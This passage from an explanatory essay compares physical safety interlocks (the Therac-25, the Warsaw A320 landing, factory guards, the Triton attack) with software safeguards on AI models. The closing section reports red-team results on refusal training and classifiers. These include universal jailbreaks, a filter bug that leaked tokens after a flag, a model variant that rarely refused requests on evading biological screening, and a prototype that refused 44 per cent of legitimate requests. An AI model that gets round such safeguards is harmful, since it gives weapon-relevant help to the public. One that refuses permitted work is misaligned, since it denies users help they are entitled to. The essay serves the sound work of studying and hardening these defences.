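$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.01$$

which takes about 46,000. The confidence here is easy to misread. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for driving tests, it means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would be very unlikely, in this case 1 per cent at most.

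Even a gate with a failure chance $p$ of exactly 1 in 10,000 per try would let an attacker through about 39 per cent of the time if the attacker had 5,000 tries. To be 99 per cent confident that an attacker has no more than a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the tester needs about 458 clean trials for every try the attacker can make, or about 2.3 million trials against 5,000 tries.

A computer may run 2.3 million trials, but some reliability requirements are far too strict to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If the system handles one input a month and each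 test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. A lock that acts only occasionally may therefore be much easier to validate than software that makes ten decisions a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument. Someone who knows only that a program has run for $t$ hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another $t$ hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure are therefore poor evidence that a million more will follow, unless the observer already had strong reasons to expect them. Physics and an inspection of the mechanism supply such reasons for the vane.

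Later work has softened this conclusion without overturning it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from a limited prior belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and combines it with road tests, taking the most pessimistic view that the belief allows. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011 and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the testing equipment was sound and its verdicts were right. Reaching the right verdicts is a serious problem for chatbots, because someone or something has to decide whether each of the 2.3 million answers was harmful. Some readers supposed that Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed numerical limit, but they denied this, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

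All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. If a gate fails on one phrase in a billion, a set of 46,000 random tests has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of including that phrase, so the gate will almost certainly pass. But an attacker doesn't choose phrases at random. They may learn from each refusal what to try next, and once they find the phrase, it may work every time. The $p$ that the tester measured is then a poor estimate of the attacker's chance of success.

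Engineers already worry about changes in operating conditions much smaller than the arrival of a person searching for failures. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a self-driving vehicle one failure probability for autumn and winter and another for spring and summer, and uses prior knowledge about how the seasons differ to apply evidence from one period to the other. Hiring people to attack the gate is sensible, but it produces a list of the failures they found, which is hard to turn into a probability for the ones they missed.

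### Adding a second gate

The obvious remedy is to add another gate behind the first. The table shows the attacker's chance of success in 5,000 tries when each gate, taken alone, has $p = 0.001$.

| Arrangement | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| One gate | 99.3% |
| Two independent gates, and a single request must pass both | 0.5% |
| Two gates, where one in ten of the requests that beat the first also beats the second | 39% |
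| Two independent gates that the attacker can beat one at a time | 96% |
| Two gates with identical weaknesses | 99.3% |

Independent gates therefore greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, but this benefit is easily lost. If the gates share a tenth of their weaknesses, the attacker's chance rises from 0.5 per cent to 39 per cent. If the attacker can solve the first gate, keep the solution and then work on the second, it rises to 96 per cent.

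Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson on whether separately written programs fail independently. The experimenters ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average about 7 times in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one and the other program is more likely to fail too.

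This matters for the common practice of using one AI model to screen another. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted separate AI systems to produce the code and its guardrails, for the same reason that developers should not be the only testers of their own work. That is good advice, but separate systems are not necessarily independent, since two models trained on much the same text may well have trouble with the same requests.

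Testing cannot easily show whether software versions fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would estimate a system failure rate several hundred times lower than the real one.

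Littlewood and Rushby found a way around the difficulty, which is to make the second gate so simple that it might have no design faults at all. Let $p_A$ be the chance that a complicated gate A fails on a random demand, and let $p_B$ be the chance that the simple gate B contains any fault. The chance that both fail on that demand is then no more than

$$p_A \times p_B$$

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever the input, so a hard input that defeats A is no evidence about whether B is faulty. The calculation cautiously assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does, and it adds a term $C$ for mistakes common to both gates, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is for.

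The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs on about 100,000 lines of code, and its requirement was to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hardwired and much simpler. Suppose that assessors think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup has a design fault, and use the value of $10^{-5}$ that Littlewood and Rushby suggest for $C$. The bound is

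$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one failure in 50,000 demands.

Those figures are for random demands, but the reasoning extends to an attacker. Assume the worst, that the attacker can always get past A. Anyone stopped by B can try again as often as they like, and if B has no fault, none of those tries will work. The chance of ever getting through is therefore at most the chance that B is faulty, however large $n$ becomes. With a 1 in 100 doubt about B, unlimited tries succeed at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for 5,000 tries at the gate that stops 999 requests in 1,000. (Physical breakdowns and the shared mistakes in $C$ come on top.)

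It is a strong argument for a simple gate, and B does not have to be hardware. Littlewood and Rushby expected both channels of such systems to be software in future. But B cannot be a learned control. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats protection software as possibly free of faults, but treats self-driving software as certain to have some because it relies on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that training a language model to suppress harmful output is bound to be imperfect, since the defects are individually rare but enormously numerous. If B is certain to have a fault, $p_B$ is 1 and there is no longer a limit on the attacker.

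### One aircraft or every copy

A worn-out vane leaves only one aircraft unprotected, because each aircraft has its own vane with its own age and history. A mechanic may also notice the wear before it causes harm. Software does not wear out, but its faults are present from the first day in every copy, so a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them.

In security, a class break is a discovery that defeats every copy of a system at once. *Class Breaks*, a 2017 essay on Schneier on Security, compares mechanical door locks with hotel card locks. A burglar needs skill and time to pick a mechanical lock and has to start again at the next door. A flaw in the card system may let one person make a card that opens every door, then publish the method so that people with no skill can use it. The essay likens this change to moving from burglaries, which affect a few houses each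 year, to floods, which affect the whole town or nobody. The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike floods, can study the defences.

Locks that all fail together can be safer than locks that fail independently. Suppose each of 1,000 locks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails. If they can fail only through one shared flaw, the chance is 0.1 per cent, but all 1,000 would fail together. On these figures, identical locks are safer if a single open lock would be a catastrophe. But the figures understate the risk, because attackers have reason to work much harder to find a flaw that opens every lock.

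Hardware can suffer class breaks too. Schneier on Security's *Locks and Full Disclosure* discusses a weakness in master-key systems, where one key opens every door in a building, that a researcher named Blaze made public. A reader's comment on the earlier essay outlines the method. Someone with an ordinary key to one door cuts test keys that differ from it in a single position, and finds the master key's depth for one pin at a time. With eight pins and eight possible depths for each, there are $8^8$, or nearly 17 million, possible keys, but the attacker needs at most 64 tests because each pin can be solved separately, the same flaw as in two gates that an attacker can beat one at a time.

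Locksmiths and criminals had known of the trick for over a century, but customers had no idea. Being able to inspect a mechanism therefore helps less than it seems to. A mechanic can see a worn part, but a bad design looks the same as a good one, and even wear can be hard to see. Ground crews passed 727 stairs that were later found to be unlocked. A short software rule is fairly easy to inspect, because an engineer can read it and compare the installed copy with the approved one digit by digit. The same comparison would show that a model's weights had not changed, but not what the model will do.

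A physical mechanism does limit how fast a class break spreads. Another reader of the essay remarked that liquid nitrogen and a hammer will open any padlock, but only one at a time. If every Cooper vane had shared a fatal flaw, a hijacker would still have had to board an aircraft each time to exploit it, whereas people can reuse a jailbreak by copying and pasting it.

### What software does better

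The same uniformity makes software quick to repair. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a newly discovered jailbreak for every user within hours. Airlines had about eight months to secure their rear exits, and someone had to work on each aircraft. If the vane had turned out to have a design fault, the whole process would have started again. (Speed is no help with open-weight models, since the developer cannot reach the copies.)

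Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. They also show that testing and repair bring diminishing returns. In tests of one military-style command and control program, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130, while the total running time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. Nearly twelve times the testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Attackers look for such faults, which ordinary users will hardly ever encounter.

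Fast repair also conflicts with having nobody on board who can switch the control off. If the owner can correct a control everywhere in an hour, a thief with the owner's credentials can disable it just as quickly. The right balance depends on how likely the rule is to need changing. Lowering an airliner's stairs in flight was never going to become a reasonable request, but rules about what a chatbot may discuss go out of date much faster.

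Software can also take more into account. The vane responds only to airflow, while a program could combine airspeed with height, the weight on the wheels and the state of the doors. Sizewell B's main system constantly tests its own equipment and works around broken parts, which the simpler backup does not do. Where no single measurement separates permitted use from forbidden use, a control that combines many signals may be the only one available, despite its complexity.

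Finally, software can keep records. A program in place of the vane could have logged the time and result of every attempt to lower the stairs in flight. After a few years, engineers would have had data from which to estimate $p$. But owners still have to collect and share the data. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that, after twenty years of growing reliance on software, the industry had gathered little evidence about which of its methods worked.

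## What have other industries learned from hardware and software interlocks?

Two radiotherapy machines, the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, provided an unplanned but close to fair comparison of hardware and software interlocks. They shared some program code, including at least one serious bug. In the older Therac-20, which had electrical and mechanical interlocks, the bug blew fuses, but in the Therac-25, where software had taken over most of the interlocks' functions, it killed two patients.

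That is good evidence for hardware, but locks have caused problems elsewhere. A lock can stop people from doing something they urgently need to do, and people who find a lock annoying often disable it, even when it protects their own hands.

### How software replaced the Therac's interlocks

The machines treat cancer with a beam of electrons. For a tumour near the skin, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration and the electrons go straight into the patient. To reach deeper tissue, the machine aims the beam at a target that turns the electrons into X-rays, and a filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs an electron beam roughly 100 times as strong. A turntable moves the equipment for each treatment into place. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, it can reach the patient at a dangerous concentration.

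Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together the Therac-25's history from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, was based on an older machine that clinics had used without a computer. The Therac-20's makers added a computer for convenience but kept the mechanical interlocks and the separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. The same program moved the turntable and checked that it was in the right place.

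In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors because it assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. It estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$ without justifying the figure. The company later told clinics that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, even 2,700 hours without a failure would support only even odds that the software would run for another 2,700 without one.

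### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines, and six patients received massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
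| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic skin ulcer; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications, while already terminally ill |

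In both Tyler cases the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program was meant to check for changes during that time. A coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. One part of the program then set the turntable for electrons, while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time.

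The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. In the March accident, the operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she usually did when the machine paused, and the beam hit the patient again.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident and found nothing. After the second, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. AECL still could not reproduce it until Hager explained that it appeared only when the typing was fast, and that is why a careful, slow tester would never have found it.

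The second Yakima accident came from a different mistake. A variable told the program whether to check the turntable's position, with zero meaning that no check was needed. The program added one to this variable every time it ran through its set-up routine, which it did several hundred times before a treatment. But the variable occupied a single byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so that

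$$255 + 1 \equiv 0 \pmod{256}$$

and on every 256th pass the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at exactly that moment. The turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient with a lamp, where no beam should ever come on, and the machine fired at full energy. AECL's repair was to give the variable a fixed value instead of adding to it. A switch that breaks the beam's circuit when the turntable is out of place has no counter to overflow.

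### The fault in the older machine

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked after a Therac-20 that students used for training. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran well for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, Borger worked out that beginners edited their entries in unusual ways and that some of those sequences set off the same bug, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

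The Therac-20's hardware had protected patients, but it had also hidden a software fault. A blown fuse was a nuisance that nobody traced to the software, so AECL still trusted the code and reused it in the Therac-25. AECL's own quality assurance manager did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety depends on the system around it. Similarly, an AI system's clean record behind a physical lock is poor evidence of what would happen without the lock.

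The Therac-25's software was bad even for its time. One person wrote it, with very little documentation and hardly any testing of its separate parts. The accidents therefore show that hardware interlocks are safer than careless software, but not that they are safer than good software.

Leveson and Turner also do not blame the software alone. AECL had no reliable way to follow up reports of injuries. After the Hamilton overdose it blamed a faulty switch, though it could not make the switch fail, and then claimed that its modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at Yakima cited this figure to explain why they had not suspected an overdose in December 1985. In September 1985, before four of the six accidents, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not announce one until February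 1987.

The final repairs included that device, a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and more than twenty changes to the software. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every dangerous software problem, but he was confident that the added hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe. The best practical argument for an independent lock is that it can protect people from a fault nobody has found yet.

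Thirty years later, Leveson reported that companies were still replacing hardware backups with software, and that software often controlled the backups they kept. She also thinks coding mistakes like the Therac's are unusual. In nearly all accidents involving software, the program correctly followed a flawed specification. Hardware built to the same specification would be no safer.

### A lock that engaged when it shouldn't have

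In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, partly because an interlock worked as designed. Two of the 70 people aboard died, one of them a pilot.

The interlock controlled the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift, and the thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. Using them in the air can cause a crash, so the aircraft's computers kept them locked until the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed. This usually means the aircraft is on the ground.

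*Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, taken from the Polish investigators' 1994 report, describes the landing. Air traffic control had warned the crew about sudden changes in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The aircraft was banking slightly against a crosswind, and its right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway. It was still moving fast enough for the wings to carry much of its weight. The left wheels touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later. The pilot tried the wheel brakes and got no response. The spoilers and thrust reversers came on when the left landing gear leg compressed. The wheel brakes came on about four seconds later, once the wheels were spinning fast enough.

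The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. A rough calculation indicates how much the delay mattered. It slowed from 154 to 72 knots (79 to 37 metres per second) over the last 1,275 metres, an average deceleration of

$$\frac{79^2 - 37^2}{2 \times 1{,}275} \approx 1.9 \text{ m/s}^2$$

If the aircraft had slowed at this rate from the first touch, at 87.5 metres per second, it would have needed about 2,000 metres to stop, and it had 2,030. That margin is much too small to show that it would have stopped in time, but it would probably have reached the end of the runway far more slowly.

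The lock worsened a landing that the crew had already made much harder than it needed to be. Their display showed a tailwind above the aircraft's limit, they had switched off the weather radar, and they did not abandon the landing when they touched down late and fast. The investigators calculated that landing at that speed on standing water required more runway than Warsaw had.

Landing gear compression distinguishes being in the air from being on the ground less reliably than the airspeed that moves the Cooper vane, because an aircraft can be rolling along a runway with one shock absorber still extended. A purely mechanical lock connected to the same two legs would have caused the same delay.

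The stakes were different too. Suppose that a lock reliably prevents a forbidden action that would otherwise happen with probability $a$ per flight and cause harm $H$. Suppose also that the crew need the same action $n$ times per flight, that the lock wrongly blocks it with probability $w$ each time, and that each wrong block causes harm $L$. The lock is worth having if

$$aH > nwL$$

For the vane in flight, $n$ is practically zero, so $w$ hardly matters. But a crew needs to slow the aircraft on every landing, so $n$ is one and $w$ has to be tiny.

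An override might have helped at Warsaw, but it would bring back the danger the lock was there to prevent. The investigators concluded that the bounce of the right wheels had convinced the crew that both sets were down, and a crew could be just as convinced of that while still in the air.

The signal from the landing gear can also affect how the reversers close. In another incident described by Airbus, a pilot selected full power before the reversers had fully opened, and the aircraft arrived at the gate with three of the four reverser doors on one engine still open. Each engine's computer used landing gear compression to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground. An interlock on a moving device has to allow for an operator reversing a command before the movement is complete.

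### Guards that workers defeat

Factory machines often have a guard with an interlock that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Safety engineers say someone has "defeated" a guard when they disable or bypass it, for instance by taping down the switch that detects an open door.

In a study publicised by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, around 1,000 experts estimated that people had defeated the protection on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines, permanently or for some tasks. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives the same estimate as a share of protective devices instead of machines, a different quantity, since one machine may have several devices. Most of the machines with defeated guards were fairly new, so old equipment was not the explanation. Some suppliers described how to defeat the guards and provided the tools.

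DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists. On average, they estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent where the safeguard was permanently out of action. A permanently defeated safeguard is especially dangerous because the next worker may not know about it.

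The drop from 37 to 27.2 per cent may not be progress, because the earlier study was about metalworking and the later estimate for wood and metal firms alone was 39.6 per cent. Still, 57 per cent of the respondents thought the problem had shrunk over the past decade. The researchers recruited them through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject.

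The survey is more useful for understanding why people defeat safety devices. Respondents said they did so most often to find and clear faults, which 63 per cent named, followed by setting up and repairing machines. Workers doing any of these jobs may need to watch the machine move from close by, which the guard prevents. About 45 per cent of respondents said that people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

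Half the respondents knew of a case where a manager had known about a defeated guard. Accidents from defeated guards were about twice as common in companies that tolerated the practice (36.8 per cent against 17.9 per cent). In Britain, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a small study for the workplace safety regulator, found that managers and machine operators regarded defeating interlocks as the norm. Defeated guards may lead to about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, according to EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022).

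KANBrief recommends that designers begin by removing the reason to defeat a guard, for example by giving the machine a safe, slow mode for repairs. They can then make the guard harder to defeat, with a switch that responds only to its own coded key, and program the machine to detect implausible signals, such as a door that never seems to open. This order is sensible because workers who can't repair a machine with the guard closed will mostly respond to a stronger switch by trying harder to defeat it.

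The safety specialists' favourite remedy was "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a moving part. These would cause fewer needless stops, but they would lack the simplicity that makes a gate switch easy to trust.

### A key in the wrong position

Large chemical plants have a safety controller, a separate computer that shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. The controller at one petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia had a key switch on its front panel. One position protected the controller's memory, and the "program" position let engineers change it.

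In 2017 attackers used the Triton malware to gain control of a plant's safety system. An executive at the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* that the system's key switch had been in the program position. His company had an interest in stressing the customer's mistakes, and he acknowledged elsewhere that the attackers had also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the product. Even so, the switch, which a person has to turn by hand, was already set to allow programming when the attackers arrived.

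The plant escaped by luck. A bug in the attackers' own code triggered a shutdown, and the investigation that followed exposed them, according to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* (2018). Otherwise the plant might have kept running normally, because a disabled safety controller looks the same as a healthy one until something goes wrong.

Schneider had already told customers never to leave the switch in the program position. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) repeated this instruction, along with advice to remove the key and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. The alarm is the most useful of these measures, since people forget instructions. A spring that returned the switch to the protected position would be better still, although engineers who had to hold the switch during a long job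 might well wedge it in the program position.

By the definitions used for AI systems, the physical key was a configurable control. Only someone on site could change its setting, which is a real obstacle for a remote attacker, but only after someone has turned the key back to the protective setting.

### Cutting the power to a cargo door

Companies converted many retired passenger 727s into freighters by cutting a large cargo door into the side. If such a door opens in flight, the aircraft may break up or become uncontrollable. Two accidents in early 1989, to a Boeing 747 and a Douglas DC-9, led the airline industry and the Federal Aviation Administration to write new criteria for judging cargo doors.

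The FAA (2002) applied these criteria to one group of converted 727s. The central one is that all power to the door must be off in flight and the crew must have no way to restore it. The locks must also be strong enough to keep the door shut against the full force of its own motors, in case the power somehow comes back.

The older conversions also had hardware interlocks, but the agency judged them unsafe. Electrical switches were supposed to cut power to the door before flight, but a single fault could leave the power on or restore it, and the door could then have opened without a command. Rain, dirt and grease made such faults more likely. An interlock made of wires and relays is still hardware, but it has more ways to fail than the Cooper vane, which is a metal plate moved by the wind.

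Checking the locks was just as unreliable. The criteria require a way to see them directly, but the three small windows fitted for this were angled so that nobody could see the locking pins. Small vent doors were meant to stand open as a warning when the cargo door was not secure, but they could look closed when they were open. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 727 Series Airplanes* (1999) describes an indicator on another group of conversions that could light up as "locked" when the door was only latched, because the two sensors shared one lamp. The 727s whose rear stairs came open in 1984 had misled their ground crews in much the same way.

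Preventing the crew from opening the cargo door in flight has almost no downside, because they never need to unload cargo then. The door lockout is therefore much like the Cooper vane, and a safer choice than the interlock at Warsaw.

### Nuclear weapons

The vane and the cargo-door criteria are both meant for aircraft whose operators want the lock to work. Designers of nuclear weapons have to plan for someone who has the weapon and wants to defeat the lock, as well as for fires and plane crashes. The general principles of their designs are public, although the details are secret.

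To prevent accidental detonation, US nuclear weapons use strong links and weak links. A strong link is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. It closes only in response to a particular pattern of signals, which lightning or a damaged cable is extremely unlikely to produce, and it can survive considerable heat and impact. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in a fire. Designers place the two close together so that they heat up together and the weak link should fail first, disabling the weapon before the strong link fails.

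Engineers normally want every part to last as long as possible, but here they choose one part to break first so that damage leads to a safe state. The Cooper vane has no such feature, so if its paddle broke off, the spring would probably leave the stairs unlocked.

To protect against thieves as well as fires, nuclear weapons have a separate coded lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents anyone without the code from arming them. Some versions shut down after too many wrong codes, so an attacker can't keep guessing. Designers place the lock deep inside the weapon, so that cutting through to it is likely to ruin something the weapon needs. A thief with enough time and skill may still be able to remove the nuclear material and build something else from it, so guards and fences have to protect the material.

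### Who gets around a lock, and why

In most of these cases, the people who bypassed the lock or left it open were authorized workers trying to do their jobs, not attackers.

| Lock | Who could bypass it | Who wanted to | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 treatment pause | The operator, with one key | The operator, after frequent false stops | Clinics asked for the source code and AECL refused |
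| Factory guard | Workers and fitters | Workers clearing faults or setting up | Yes, but managers often tolerated what they found |
| Safety controller's key switch | Staff at the plant | Engineers changing the program, and later the attackers | Yes, by looking at the key |
| A320 landing interlock | Nobody on board | The crew, for nine seconds | Yes, and it worked as designed |
| Freighter cargo door under the criteria | Nobody on board | Nobody on a normal flight | Yes, through windows that show the locks |

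False stops are a large part of the reason. One radiation therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If a machine paused only ten times a day for harmless reasons and once in 500 working days for a dangerous one, an operator who always pressed "proceed" would be right 5,000 times out of 5,001. No amount of training is likely to keep an operator cautious after that many harmless pauses, and the Tyler operator had been taught that an overdose was virtually impossible. Before either Tyler accident, the Canadian regulator had asked AECL to remove the "proceed" option for dose-rate faults. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could use it in a row from five to three.

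A lock that nobody can bypass avoids this problem, but the lack of a bypass, which makes the cargo door safe, made the Warsaw landing worse. A lock on something people do every day will need very few false stops, or its users will become the people most likely to bypass it.

Inspection matters most for locks that rarely have to stop anything, because they can be broken for years without anyone noticing. Leveson points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify, such as measurements and test results, and does not allow predicted probabilities. The Navy set up the programme after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. Before then, it had been losing about one submarine every three years. In the 54 years that followed, it lost none that the programme covered. Other things also changed over that time, so the rule about evidence can't explain the whole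 improvement.

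## How well do software restrictions on AI models hold?

The main way to find out whether a language model's restrictions hold is to attack them, whereas a ground crew can check a freighter's cargo door by looking at its locks, if the windows are in the right place. Developers hire people to attack their models, a practice known as red-teaming, and some also let government testers try. The best safeguards have become much harder to get past, but determined experts still manage it.

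A large AI company usually combines several restrictions. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, screens conversations with separate classifiers, reserves some capabilities for approved customers, and limits what the model can access when it works as an agent.

### Refusal training

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer collects examples of them along with harmless requests that look similar, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and grades the model's replies to both. Training then makes the better-graded replies more likely. The model learns a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but that tendency may be weak for requests unlike those it was trained on.

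Refusal training alone did little to stop practised attacks in a well-documented test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes thousands of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against a Claude model with no other safeguard. The attempts succeeded 86 per cent of the time. The team had already discarded any that failed on a model without refusal training, so refusal training accounts for the 14 per cent that failed.

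A sample of questions from human attackers gave a similar result. Success fell from about 16 per cent without refusal training to about 14 per cent with it. (The team thinks both figures are low because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions.)

Newer models do not necessarily refuse more reliably than those older ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside check of OpenAI's latest flagship model in the weeks before its release on 17 November. The testers had several variants with different safeguards switched on. With the separate biology classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

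The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would have missed the gap. The fuses in the Therac-20 hid a software fault in the same way. Testers have to switch off the outer layer to learn whether the inner one works, and outside groups can do that only with the developer's permission.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a published report of safety tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, records that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On the company's chat site, written safety instructions that accompany every conversation improved its behaviour, so a configurable control was compensating for a weakness in what the model had learned.

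### Screening the conversation

Sharma and colleagues mainly proposed using classifiers to screen the model's inputs and outputs. They began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is allowed and prohibited. For chemical weapons, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but prohibits explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote examples of allowed and prohibited requests and answers, and the team produced more by paraphrasing and translating them.

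Two classifiers learned from the results. One reads the user's request. The other reads the model's answer as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If the tokens so far are $t_1, \ldots, t_k$, the system cuts the answer off as soon as

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_k) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more innocent conversations. Unlike taxiing and flight, harmless and harmful questions about chemistry overlap, so any threshold will get some of them wrong.

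Anthropic's first prototype erred heavily towards blocking. The company invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks than about one lucky answer, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need reliable help with most of them.

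The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's.

But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, so some of its security came from refusing legitimate requests.

One report did look like a universal jailbreak at first. The learned classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a mistake in the ordinary software that was supposed to act on those flags let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

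The best-known figures come from a more practical version that the team built next. Jailbreak success on the automated attempts fell from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7 per cent. However, the human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, which was too strict to use, so neither test showed that one system could be both strong and practical.

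People later broke a practical version by attacking it at length. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports these attacks and the redesigns that followed. It counts a failure as serious if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attackers' queries | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 queries |
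|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Four of the thirteen attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average. One attack did the same against the single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, after 100 hours.

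The counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the older system's failure rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 serious failures on average, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be

$$e^{-4.2}\left(1 + 4.2 + \frac{4.2^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.21$$

so the single classifier's result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. Adding the two newer systems together gives seven failures where the old rate predicts about fifteen, which would happen by luck only about 2 per cent of the time. (This treats the failures as independent and the old rate as exact, and neither is quite true.) The improvement is probably real, but it amounts to roughly halving the failure rate.

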